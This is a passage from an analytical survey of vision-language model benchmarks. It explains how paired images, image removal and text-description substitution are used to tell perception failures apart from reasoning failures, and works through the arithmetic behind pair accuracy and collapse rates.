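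### Changing a detail to see whether the interpretation follows

MVP-Bench, also from 2024, has low-level questions about what an image contains and high-level questions about what the scene means. Kanade and Ganu count 5 low-level and 13 high-level categories in it. It also includes images edited so that one detail changes the meaning of the scene, such as replacing the bag a man is carrying with a gun. A low-level question is about the object, and a high-level question is about what the man is doing or whether he is a threat.

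If a model still describes the edited picture as a man out shopping, its answer about the object shows whether it missed the gun or saw it but didn't revise its interpretation. But high-level questions are harder to grade than questions about objects, because a man with a gun could also be a hunter or a police officer.

Models in 2024 did worse on MVP-Bench's high-level questions than on its low-level ones. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) seems to report the reverse. Three commercial models took 51 tests that clinicians and psychologists use on people. The models matched or outperformed people on straightforward tests of high-level recognition but had great difficulty with most tests of low-level and mid-level vision.

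The two results are compatible because the studies use "low-level" differently. MVP-Bench counts detecting that an object is present as low-level, while the neuropsychological study counts recognizing an object as high-level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) draws the line where the neuropsychological study does, treating color and contrast as low-level and anything that involves meaning as high-level. Together, the results describe models that were good at naming objects but weaker at judging basic visual properties and at interpreting what the objects meant in the scene.

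*Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the second weakness again. It labeled 3,173 objects with their material, physical attributes, function and affordances (what a person could do with them), so that it could test both what an object is and what follows from its properties. Leading models recognized objects well but did 10% to 20% worse on questions about properties, especially when the answer took several steps. This drop is not entirely a failure of conception. A question about material may test sight as much as knowledge, because a person can often see that a cup is made of glass.

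### What counts as a perception question

The disagreement over whether naming things counts as perception extends to other tasks. In *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), perception includes matching visible features to concepts such as objects, events and poses. *Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* classifies emotion recognition as perception, but notes that it often depends on context that isn't visible.

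*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) lists knowledge-based questions as a perception task, although it describes them as requiring common sense and world knowledge beyond what the image shows. A model that lacks this knowledge therefore gets a lower perception score.

Even when the categories are clear, the result can depend on which question is asked. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method elsewhere with the same geometry problem but a different knowledge question, asking for the sum of two marked angles. GPT-4o could fail the question about the general formula but pass this one, and the same correct answer of 145° would then look better founded.

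### Hints, and parts that never meet

An extra question can also change the answer it is meant to explain. Asking what the statue is holding, for example, directs the model to that part of the image. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) put up to 16 questions about one image into a single prompt and found that earlier questions help models perceive the image. For one set of photographs, the researchers rotated five questions through ten orders so that each appeared twice in every position, which separates the effect of a question's position from that of its difficulty.

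Asking each question in a new conversation removes the hint, but a model whose answers vary between tries may get the main question right and a simpler one wrong by chance. The extra questions also take a lot of work to write. *See, Think, Use* (2026) points out that such tests depend on known correct answers or on extra questions written for each item, and MMEvalPro needed 4,276 new questions.

A harder problem is that answering separate questions about perception and knowledge correctly doesn't prove that a model used the two together. With the painting of Saints Peter and Paul, a model may see the keys when asked about them and know whose attribute they are, but still fail to name Peter. It might not have noticed the keys without the prompt, or might have noticed them without recalling what they stand for. In either case, it would answer both simpler questions correctly. Models also sometimes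 answer the full question without using both abilities, as when a model recalls the right formula for the angle and doesn't need the figure.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) avoids some of this by removing steps from the task instead of adding questions. A model sees one image that fits a hidden rule and a few that don't. It has to find the rule and apply it to a new image. The researchers compare versions of the task that differ in a single step. If A is the score with images, R the score when the model works from its own written description of each image's attributes, and T the score when it gets the correct attributes, then

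1 − A = (1 − T) + (T − R) + (R − A)

The three terms are the loss from errors in finding and applying the rule, the loss from misreading attributes, and the extra loss from reasoning over images instead of text. They always add up to the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. One version of the task uses only images that the model has read correctly, which resembles the staging in *VLind-Bench*.

On the text version, which had no images, ten models scored between 0.46 and 0.69, so even the best lost 0.31 to inference alone. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that only 5% of failures were reasoning errors, but their benchmark asks about scenes that people readily understand, whereas here the model has to discover a rule from a handful of examples.

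## The same question asked over several images

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the image so that the right answer changes. If a model says that a dog is facing left, they show it a picture of a dog facing right and ask again. A model that relies only on the wording of the question will give the same answer both times and get one of the pictures wrong.

The model earns credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every image. Most of these tests use two images per question, and their main score is pair accuracy, the share of image pairs where the model answers correctly for both images.

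### The arithmetic of pairs

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each is right for one of two images. A model that ignores the images and always gives the same answer to the same words gets 50% of the images right, but never both images in a pair. A model that flips a coin also gets 50% of the images right on average, but it gets both images right in 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, of the pairs.

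Let a be the share of images a model answers correctly, and P its pair accuracy. Then

share of pairs with exactly one right answer = 2(a − P)

share of pairs with no right answer = 1 − 2a + P

Neither share can be negative, so P must be between 2a − 1 and a. A model that is right on 80% of the images can therefore have a pair accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%.

| How the model behaves | Images right | Pairs right |
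|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer to the same question | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Reads 60% of pairs correctly, repeats one answer on the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Makes errors independently on each image | 80% | 64% |
| Fails both images in a fifth of the pairs, and none elsewhere | 80% | 80% |

A model that uses the image on only 60% of the pairs still gets 80% of the individual images right, because it gives the same answer to both images in each remaining pair and one of those answers is correct. Its pair accuracy is 60%, the share of pairs on which it used the image.

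Real models' errors are seldom independent. Some pairs are harder than others, so errors tend to occur together in the harder pairs, which pushes pair accuracy above a². Pair accuracy below a² is a sign that the model often gives the same answer for both images.

In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 48 pairs of photographs. Each pair came with a claim that one object was to the left or right of another, which was true of one photograph and false of the other. When the researchers replaced the photographs with a gray image, five of the models got exactly 50% of the answers right and no pair entirely right. This result was inevitable because the two gray prompts for each pair were identical, and the researchers sent the prompt only once and graded the reply against both photographs. The control confirms that the pairs are balanced but doesn't measure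 how well the models see.

On the real photographs, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B got 81.5% of the images and 67.2% of the pairs right, close to the 66.4% of pairs expected if its errors were independent. The older LLaVA-1.6 7B got 53.7% of the images right but only 15.6% of the pairs, far below the expected 28.8%. The only possible answers were yes and no, so a model that got only one photograph in a pair right gave the same answer for both. LLaVA did this on 76% of the pairs. GPT-4o, which got 65.6% of the images and 35.4% of the pairs right, did it on 60%.

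Pair accuracy also falls more than single-image accuracy when something distracts a model from the image. Ma and colleagues added a line to the prompt that restated the question with its two objects swapped, and told the models that this line might be inaccurate. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on single images fell by 9.6 points, to 71.9%, and its pair accuracy fell by 20.3 points, to 46.9%. Because each pair has two images, pair accuracy falls twice as much if every new error is in a different pair that the model previously got right.

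### Pairs of real photographs

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, introduced the design on a large scale because answers in VQA, a collection of questions about photographs, could often be guessed without looking at the photograph. In the original version, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Anyone who answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the question writers could see the pictures and mostly asked about things that were there.

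For each question, the researchers showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original one. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

The best model trained on the old set scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the new, balanced ones. A model that received only the question fell by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%. The best model's lead barely changed, from 12.2 points to 12.8, so the balanced set mainly removed points that models had earned by guessing from the question. Retraining both models on a balanced set the same size as the old one widened the lead to 14.6 points, which suggests that the better model had learned from the old training data to rely on the text.

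VQA v2.0 scores each image separately, so a model given no image could still score 41%. Goyal and colleagues also couldn't find a second photograph for 22% of the questions. These included questions with the strongest priors, such as what color a banana is, because the collection had too few photographs of bananas that weren't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

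*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) built its benchmark, MMVP, from 150 pairs of photographs that the vision encoder CLIP confuses. The two photographs in a pair had to have nearly identical CLIP vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way) but clearly different vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone (below 0.6). The researchers looked for the detail that CLIP had missed and wrote a simple question about it, such as which way a dog is facing.

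People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so by the formula above they got both questions right in at least 91.4% of the pairs. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% of pairs expected from random guessing. A model that scores below 25% must give the same answer to both photographs more often than random guessing would.

MMVP provides more evidence about causes than most paired tests. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that use CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 across nine categories. Adding DINOv2's output to LLaVA's visual tokens improved its answers, so at least some of the errors came from the encoder. But the researchers chose the pairs because CLIP confuses them, so MMVP can't show how often errors on ordinary images come from the encoder.

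### Removing objects, crossing questions and inventing images

Two similar photographs usually differ in many ways, and a model can use any of those differences to answer. Photographs of surfers and skiers have different backgrounds, for example, so a model could name the sport from the background alone. Editing a single image gives a tighter comparison. BEAF removes one object from a photograph. The answer to whether that object is present should then change from yes to no, while answers about everything else in the picture should stay the same. HallusionBench, from 2023, also includes altered images and is designed to distinguish errors that come from language from errors in reading the picture, such as misreading an optical illusion.

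NaturalBench, from 2024, returns to natural photographs but combines two images with two questions. Each question has a different answer on each image, and each image has a different answer to each question. This gives four answers and three stricter scores:

- **Question accuracy:** the share of questions that the model answers correctly on both images. This is the same as pair accuracy.
- **Image accuracy:** the share of images on which the model answers both questions correctly. A model that responds to the image but ignores the question scores zero.
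- **Group accuracy:** the share of groups in which all four answers are right.

Random guessing would give 25% question accuracy, 25% image accuracy and 6.25% group accuracy. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for three older open models. LLaVA-1.5 7B got 67.3% of single answers right, with a question accuracy of 37.7%, an image accuracy of 43.8% and a group accuracy of 12.7%. A model that gets 67.3% of single answers right must have a question accuracy of at least 34.6%, so nearly all of LLaVA's errors came from giving both images the same answer. Cambrian-8B did somewhat better, getting 71.5% of single answers and 19.4% of groups right.

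Luo and colleagues also built their own benchmark, ViLP, which has three images for each of its 300 questions. Only one image fits the answer the wording suggests. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck comes with a picture of a giraffe and with pictures in which another animal, such as an elephant or a camel, has the longest neck. Image generators made the pictures, because photographs of such things don't exist. In one version of the test, each question follows a true but misleading fact that points toward the answer the wording suggests.

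Given only the text of this version, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92.3% of the questions and never gave an unexpected one. With the images, it answered correctly on 91.0% of the expected images and 66.2% of the unexpected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on the unexpected images, at 70.0%, while people scored 98.3%. The third image tests whether a model can handle the question when nothing contradicts its prior. GPT-4o usually could, so its lower score on the unexpected images isn't due to confusing questions. It could still be due to perception, because an elephant with a giraffe's neck is unlikely and may also be harder for a model to recognize.

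ViLP's scores are averages over single images, so they don't show how often a model answered a question correctly for all three of its images. For GPT-4o, this share could be anywhere from 23% to 66%. LLaVA-OneVision 72B scored 1.7%, largely because it wrote long analyses when answers had to be one word. The misleading facts lowered LLaVA-1.5 13B's score, as intended, but they raised GPT-4o's score on the unexpected images from 56.0% to 66.2%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the facts helped GPT-4o by making clear what the question was about.

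### Where newer models stand

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores, from 24 models tested in May 2026. It uses 687 pairs of pictures in which a small change to the picture changes the answer to the question. A program drew 515 of the pairs, and an image generator made the other 172 by editing pictures from a collection of mathematics problems. The changes affect the number of objects (such as tiger faces in a crowded scene), a visible property (such as a weight label), a position, or a rule shown in the picture (such as the angle of a mirror that reflects a laser).

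As well as pair accuracy, Zhu and colleagues report a collapse rate:

collapse rate = (pairs with one right answer, where the model gave both images the same answer) / (pairs with at least one right answer)

The score leaves out pairs where the model gave no right answer, so that it doesn't count questions the model couldn't do at all. The table shows six of the models. The column for exactly one right answer is calculated from the two columns before it, using the formula given earlier.

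| | Images right | Both right | Exactly one right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 47.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 26.4% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 28.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. GPT-4o gave both images the same answer in about three quarters of the pairs where it got exactly one right. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 39% of such pairs. In the other 61%, its answer changed with the image, or it gave no valid answer for one of the images. When the answer changes but is still wrong, the model seems more likely to have misread the image than ignored it.

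Some of the differences between models come from how the researchers ran the test. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 reasoned at full effort, while the other models used a low default setting. Kimi's low collapse rate may also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues note that when models run out of space before answering, there is no answer to compare, which lowers the collapse rate of models that are often cut off. The researchers also dropped pairs that models found too easy, so the scores understate how well models do on simple changes.

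Models collapsed more often when the researchers changed fewer of the relevant objects in a picture, both on counting and on positions. Collapse was also more common on tasks that involve following a path than on arithmetic, and rates differed by more than 30 points across task types. We would expect both results if models often fail to see the change. The difficulty with paths also agrees with BabyVision, in which Chen and colleagues found that models lost track of lines that cross.

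Tools for enlarging parts of the picture didn't solve the problem, at least for small models. Five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to use such tools had pair accuracies between 7.1% and 10.6%, compared with 9.2% for the original model. Their collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%, and the original's was 53.0%.

### Seeing the second image after answering the first

In the main VisualFLIP test, a model sees the original and edited images in separate conversations. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model answers the question about the original image and then receives the edited one in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus had a pair accuracy of 80.2% in separate conversations but only 49.3% in a single one, where it repeated its first answer in 39.2% of the cases counted. Since it could answer most of these questions when it saw each image alone, poor perception is unlikely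 to explain the whole drop. The earlier answer seems to have influenced the later one.

Results differed for other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pair accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-4o's rose from 23.3% to 31.0%, perhaps because the edit was easier to notice with the original image still in the conversation. However, the single-conversation runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while the separate runs allowed 4,096, so a model that needs long responses to reason would do worse in a single conversation for that reason alone.

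*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* describes a more extreme version, in which the image is replaced after the model has reasoned about it. Models often write things like "let me check the figure again" while they reason. To test whether they do check, the researchers swapped in an image that looked similar but had a different meaning. Across 800 pairs, Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL mostly missed the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. These models may be able to read the new image perfectly well, but the result shows that a model writing that it will look again is poor evidence that it did.

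### When the answer should stay the same

Paired tests measure visual sensitivity, the degree to which a model's answer changes when the relevant content of the image changes. A good model also needs invariance, meaning that its answer stays the same when only irrelevant things change. For example, it should still recognize a cup if the cup moves to the left of the picture or the photographer steps back. Neither property is enough alone, since a model can be sensitive just by answering at random and invariant just by always saying "yes".

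Zhu and colleagues tested five models with edits to parts of the picture that affect the answer and edits of the same size to parts that don't. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the relevant edits but also after 40% of the irrelevant ones, so some of its apparent sensitivity is instability. The other three models changed their answers after 76% or 77% of the relevant edits and 18% to 25% of the irrelevant ones. Asking each model about the unedited image twice would show how much of this changing is ordinary variation between tries.

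Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied invariance on a larger scale in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*. Their benchmark, V2R-Bench, varies the position, size, orientation and surroundings of objects in about 428,000 images. Two basic tasks are naming an object from 90 categories and saying which of eight directions an arrow points in.

The 21 models did surprisingly badly. When the researchers varied the position, GPT-4o named 31.5% of the objects and read 78.2% of the arrows correctly. The researchers examined seven open models more closely, and all were slightly better near the edges of the image than in the middle. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, read 35.9% of the arrows correctly near the edges and 27.2% in the middle. LLaVA's accuracy fell as objects got smaller and leveled off once an object took up about a hundredth of the image.

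V2R-Bench also gives each model a robustness score, which needs to be read together with its accuracy. One part of it is consistency:

consistency = 1 − (standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the variations)

A model that is always wrong has a standard deviation of zero, and so perfect consistency. Phi-3-Vision named 1.5% of the objects, barely above the 1.1% expected from guessing among 90 categories, yet its robustness score was 96.8%. With an accuracy that low, consistency can't fall below about 88%. The published results also give two models the same robustness score in seven of eight columns, which looks like a mistake. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

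The benchmark in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) records a model's answer to a clean image, then makes slightly altered copies and labels each by whether the model's answer changes. Each model needs its own labels, because an alteration that changes one model's answer may not affect another's. A changed answer shows instability whether or not the original answer was right.

### Taking the image or its evidence away

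A simpler control is to remove the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, asked six open models questions about 540 images from existing benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them, so language priors alone can't account for many of their right answers.

A model's score without the image has to be compared with the score expected from guessing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models got 94% to 98% right with the images and 50% to 57% without them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On A-OKVQA, which requires general knowledge, they got 38% to 51% without the images. That is above the 25% expected from guessing among A-OKVQA's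 four options, although Lan and colleagues call it near chance.

The way the image is removed also affects the results. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a gray picture, it answered in the required format and got 50% right. When they gave it no picture, it almost never gave a valid answer and scored about 0%. A low score without the image may therefore mean that the model did not guess, rather than that it had no prior to guess from. With badly blurred pictures, GPT-4o gave ViLP's expected answers less often than with no pictures.

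Removing the whole image shows only that a model uses something in it. To find out whether models use the relevant part, Lan and colleagues removed visual information in stages. They first deleted random visual tokens after the encoder had produced them. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B lost only about 3% on POPE. An encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still contain information about the patches whose tokens were deleted. Blacking out 75% of the image had a larger effect, but the models still answered 76% to 81% of the questions correctly.

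The researchers then hid the object in pictures that did contain it. The table shows how often four of the models still answered that it was there.

| | Original picture | Object blacked out | Surrounding box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

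The results for blacked-out objects are easy to overinterpret. Blacking out only the object leaves its outline, and a person who saw a black, glove-shaped patch on a baseball player's hand would also say there was a glove. Covering the whole box around the object removes the outline, and the models said "yes" less often. Even then, "yes" can be a sensible guess, because the scene suggests what is hidden.

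Replacing the object with something unrelated is a fairer test, because nothing is hidden and the right answer is "no". The models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time, and the largest Qwen3-VL model did no better than the two smaller ones. All these models are open and of modest size, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems. But they show that a high score on POPE is weak evidence that a model used the image to check for the object, since models often report a glove just because the scene is a baseball field.

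Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". With no image, six of the seven never gave that answer, and the other gave it 11% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" for 81% of pictures that were mostly random noise, so it could give that answer, but a missing picture didn't lead it to do so.

### What a failed pair leaves unexplained

When a model fails by giving the same answer to both images of a pair, we can't tell from that alone whether it missed the change between them, reasoned badly about it, or saw it and answered from habit (a use failure). Zhu and colleagues say their collapse rate can't separate language priors, memorized answers and errors of perception.

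An unchanged answer can also hide a partial reaction. For the yes/no questions, Lan and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other:

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each word. Hiding or replacing the object reduced the margin, but often not enough to change "yes" to "no". The models had detected something about the edit, but a test that records only the final answer treats them like a model that detected nothing.

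Training models to rely more on the image hasn't settled the cause either. Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to give an answer a higher probability with the intact image than with a corrupted one. Its score on ViLP's unexpected images rose from 29.7% to 34.2%, and its group accuracy on NaturalBench rose from 12.7% to 14.2%. Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B when its output depended on the relevant part of the picture. Its pair accuracy, averaged equally over the four kinds of edit, rose from 8.5% to 13.7%, but training that rewarded only correct answers had already brought it to 12.2%. Such small gains could mean that the models couldn't see the evidence, or that the training was a weak way to make them use it.

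A model may pass a pair by guessing both answers correctly, or by reacting to a trace left by the editing instead of to the edited object. Zhu and colleagues looked for such traces by eye but didn't measure them. Pairs drawn by a program avoid these traces, because the same code draws both pictures and they differ only where the program changed them.

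## Replacing the image with a description

A model that fails on a pair of images may have misread them or reasoned badly about what it saw. To separate these causes, researchers can replace the images with a written description and ask the same question, a method called text replacement. If the model succeeds with a correct description, the original failure came from perception. If it still fails, its reasoning or knowledge is at fault, though it may also have misread the images.

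The description has to contain the evidence but not the conclusion. For the question about whether the bananas are ripe, "The bananas are mostly green" is suitable, but "unripe bananas" leaves the model nothing to infer.

An early example is Prism, a 2024 framework in which a VLM describes the image and a separate language model answers from the description. If several VLMs are paired with the same language model, differences in their scores come from their descriptions. *See, Think, Use* includes a similar text probe. Vo and colleagues replace just one piece of visual information, the identity of the pictured thing, by naming it in the question.

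### Who writes the description

Descriptions written by people, or by the program that generated the image, are the closest substitute for correct perception because they are usually accurate. But people are expensive and tend to interpret what they describe. A stronger model is cheaper, but it makes its own mistakes and may do some of the reasoning as it describes. To limit this reasoning, researchers often hide the question from the describer.

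The tested model can also write the description, which will usually repeat whatever the model misread. If the model still answers better from its description than from the image, it probably had the information already and failed to use it. Two of the studies below draw opposite conclusions from this result.

### Abstract puzzles

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, which appeared in December 2025 and at the ACL conference in July 2026, studies puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle gives example pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AI companies often cite ARC scores as evidence of reasoning ability. The paper argues that models fail these puzzles mainly because they misperceive the grids. It notes that people also find the puzzles much harder when the grids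 are written as lists of numbers.

The researchers used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a simpler version of ARC with smaller grids. In ACRE, the model is shown which objects make a board light up and predicts whether new combinations will. In Bongard-LOGO, it is shown drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and classifies a new drawing.

The model first described each image in isolation, so it couldn't compare images to work out the rule at this stage. It then solved the puzzle using both the images and its descriptions, which means the descriptions didn't replace the images.

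| | Model | Images only | Images and the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The gains were 11 to 13 points. On Bongard-LOGO, where guessing would score 50%, the descriptions nearly doubled GPT-4o's lead over guessing.

The researchers also paired a strong describer with a weaker reasoner. When GPT-4o described the ACRE images and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the score was 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93.0% alone, so better descriptions closed most of the gap between the two models. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning and attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, which was perception in about 80% of failures.

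*A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs* (Vaishnav and Tammet, 2025) reports a similar pattern with photographs. In each of its 500 main puzzles, six photographs follow a rule, such as showing a group at a wedding reception, and six don't. The model must decide whether a 13th photograph follows it. Here the descriptions did replace the images. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B scored 55.1% with its own descriptions and 91.0% with GPT-4o's. Language models that can't process images scored up to 93.0% with GPT-4o's descriptions, slightly above the human average of 91.0%.

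### Whether better perception explains the whole gain

The ARC paper goes too far in attributing the gain from a model's own descriptions solely to better perception. Its argument is that describing images one at a time doesn't make the rule easier to find, but the prompts told the model to look for things that people readily notice, such as objects, colors and shapes. In one ARC puzzle, a small block in the corner of the grid shows how far to rotate a larger object. A description that lists a block and an object has already divided the grid into the right parts, and choosing those parts is arguably some of the abstraction the puzzle is meant to test.

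The photographic puzzles show this more clearly. Vaishnav and Tammet asked for a summary of each image's content and context. If six summaries mention a wedding reception, the solver only has to notice the repeated phrase. The language model Qwen2.5 14B solved 90.5% of the puzzles from Pixtral 12B's descriptions, so those descriptions generally contained enough information. LLaVA 7B solved only 68.6% from the same descriptions but 80.6% from GPT-4o's, so better descriptions also seem to make up for weak reasoning.

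Describing each image also makes the model write much more text before it answers, and this extra computation alone can improve accuracy a great deal. When Vaishnav and Tammet showed GPT-4o all 13 photographs at once, it scored 61.6% with a minimal prompt and 80.0% with one that asked for an analysis, a rule and a description of the last photograph. That gain is larger than any from the model's own descriptions in the ARC paper. A fairer control would ask the model to write an equally long text about each image without suggesting what to look for.

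The 80% figure is based on the earliest error in each failed solution, so it hides any later errors. Across the samples from the three sets of puzzles, the models failed 120 puzzles with images alone, 103 because of perception and 17 because of reasoning. With their own descriptions, they failed 96, 62 because of perception and 34 because of reasoning. Perception errors fell by 41, but the models solved only 24 more puzzles because reasoning errors doubled. The models would probably have made reasoning errors on some of the puzzles labeled as perception failures even if they had perceived the images correctly.

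GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models solve such puzzles. *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models had already approached or matched human performance on ARC. But many systems receive ARC grids as text, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can read the pictures.

### When a model's own captions help

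Weng and colleagues offer a different explanation of why a model's own descriptions help. They used images with everyday objects, such as chairs, placed in the corners. The questions asked what an object was, where it was, or whether two objects matched, sometimes across several images.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned each image with the objects' categories and locations. The researchers then gave the model either these captions alone or the captions with the images. In another condition, they replaced the images with correct captions taken from the data used to generate the images.

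| | Images only | Own captions only | Images and own captions | Correct captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Locating objects | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| Remembering locations | 42.2% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 89.6% |
| Hardest combined location tasks | 29.3% | 46.7% | 36.5% | 61.3% |

The model gained 29 points on locating objects when it worked from its own captions. So it must often have been able to extract the locations from the images, even though it didn't use them when it answered directly. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is combining visual information with reasoning, and that neither perception nor reasoning alone explains the failures. They found similar gains with GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

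The best evidence for their view is that the model located 73.0% of objects from its captions alone but only 54.5% when it also had the images. Extra computation can't explain the difference, because the captions contained the same information and took the same amount of writing to produce in both conditions. The images seem to have interfered with the model's use of the text.

Perception was still a problem, though. Correct captions raised the location score by another 26 points, so the model's own captions must often have been wrong. Some of the 29 points may come from the way the model was asked to caption the images. The prompt asked for exactly the two properties that the questions tested, which told the model what to look for. The model also described the images one at a time, whereas many of the original questions presented several together.

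This reading also changes the interpretation of the ARC result. If GPT-4o can describe a grid well enough to improve its own answer, it had at least some access to the relevant information, so its original mistake may be closer to a failure to use that information than a failure to perceive it. But writing a description may make a model extract details it would otherwise have missed, and neither study rules this out.

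### Correct captions for physics and geometry

Human-written captions avoid this ambiguity. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) tested five models on physics and geometry problems, giving each model the question with the diagram, with its own caption of the diagram, with a human-written caption, or with nothing else. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

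| | Question only | Diagram | Model's own caption | Human-written caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason (physics) | 28.6% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| PhysUniBench (physics) | 33.9% | 35.4% | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| SeePhys (physics) | 22.9% | 26.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 13.1% | 46.9% | 42.1% | 73.2% |
| OlympiadBench (geometry) | 28.9% | 32.1% | 33.9% | 32.4% |

The clearest result comes from Geometry3K, where models rarely solve problems without the diagram and human-written captions raise accuracy by 26 points. On PhysReason, the diagram adds almost nothing to the question, so misreading it can't explain most failures there unless models extract hardly anything useful from it.

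Jaiswal and colleagues also calculated what share of each model's failures with the diagram it fixed when given the human-written caption. In physics, the share ranged from 7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A better description helps only if the model can do the physics, so Gemini's high rate suggests that it could reason through many of the problems but had misperceived the diagrams. In geometry, the rates ranged from 33% to 58%.

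These rates probably overstate the role of perception. The human-written captions list the diagram's contents and values but also explain the relevant principles step by step. The instructions for physics captions suggest identifying forces and setting up equations. A model that solves the problem after reading such an explanation may have read the diagram correctly but needed help with the physics.

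A recovery rate also does not count problems that the model solved from the diagram but failed with the caption. For Gemini, the captions fixed 54% of failures in geometry. That alone would have raised its accuracy by about 19 points, but accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 67.0%, so Gemini must have failed many problems it had solved before. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between tries.

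On Geometry3K, Gemini scored 75.7% with its own captions and 84.7% with human-written ones, so the human captions must have fixed at least 9 problems in every 100. This contradicts the paper's report that human captions fixed none of the geometry problems Gemini had failed with its own captions. The paper uses that result to classify these failures as purely failures of reasoning.

It is also hard to judge from a caption whether a model has seen enough to solve a problem. A GPT-4V judge rated only 21.3% of Gemini's captions for Geometry3K fully correct, yet Gemini solved 75.7% of the problems from those captions. The judge required the description, explanation and values to all be right, but a problem may depend on only one angle or length.

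### Improving perception or reasoning separately

Text replacement can also run in the other direction, with a stronger model reasoning from the tested model's description. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions in a method called PARA (Perception and Reasoning Attribution), which takes the questions a model gets wrong and measures how many each direction fixes.

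For perception, a stronger model describes the image without seeing the question, and the tested model answers using the description. For reasoning, the tested model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. A question counts toward the reasoning measure only if the stronger model can also answer it from the original image. The two measures are

perceptual headroom = (failures fixed by a better description) / (all failures)

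reasoning headroom = (failures fixed by a better reasoner) / (all failures)

These shares can overlap and needn't add up to 100%. Here is an invented example of a model with 100 failures:

| | Better reasoner fixes it | Better reasoner doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better description fixes it | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Better description doesn't | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

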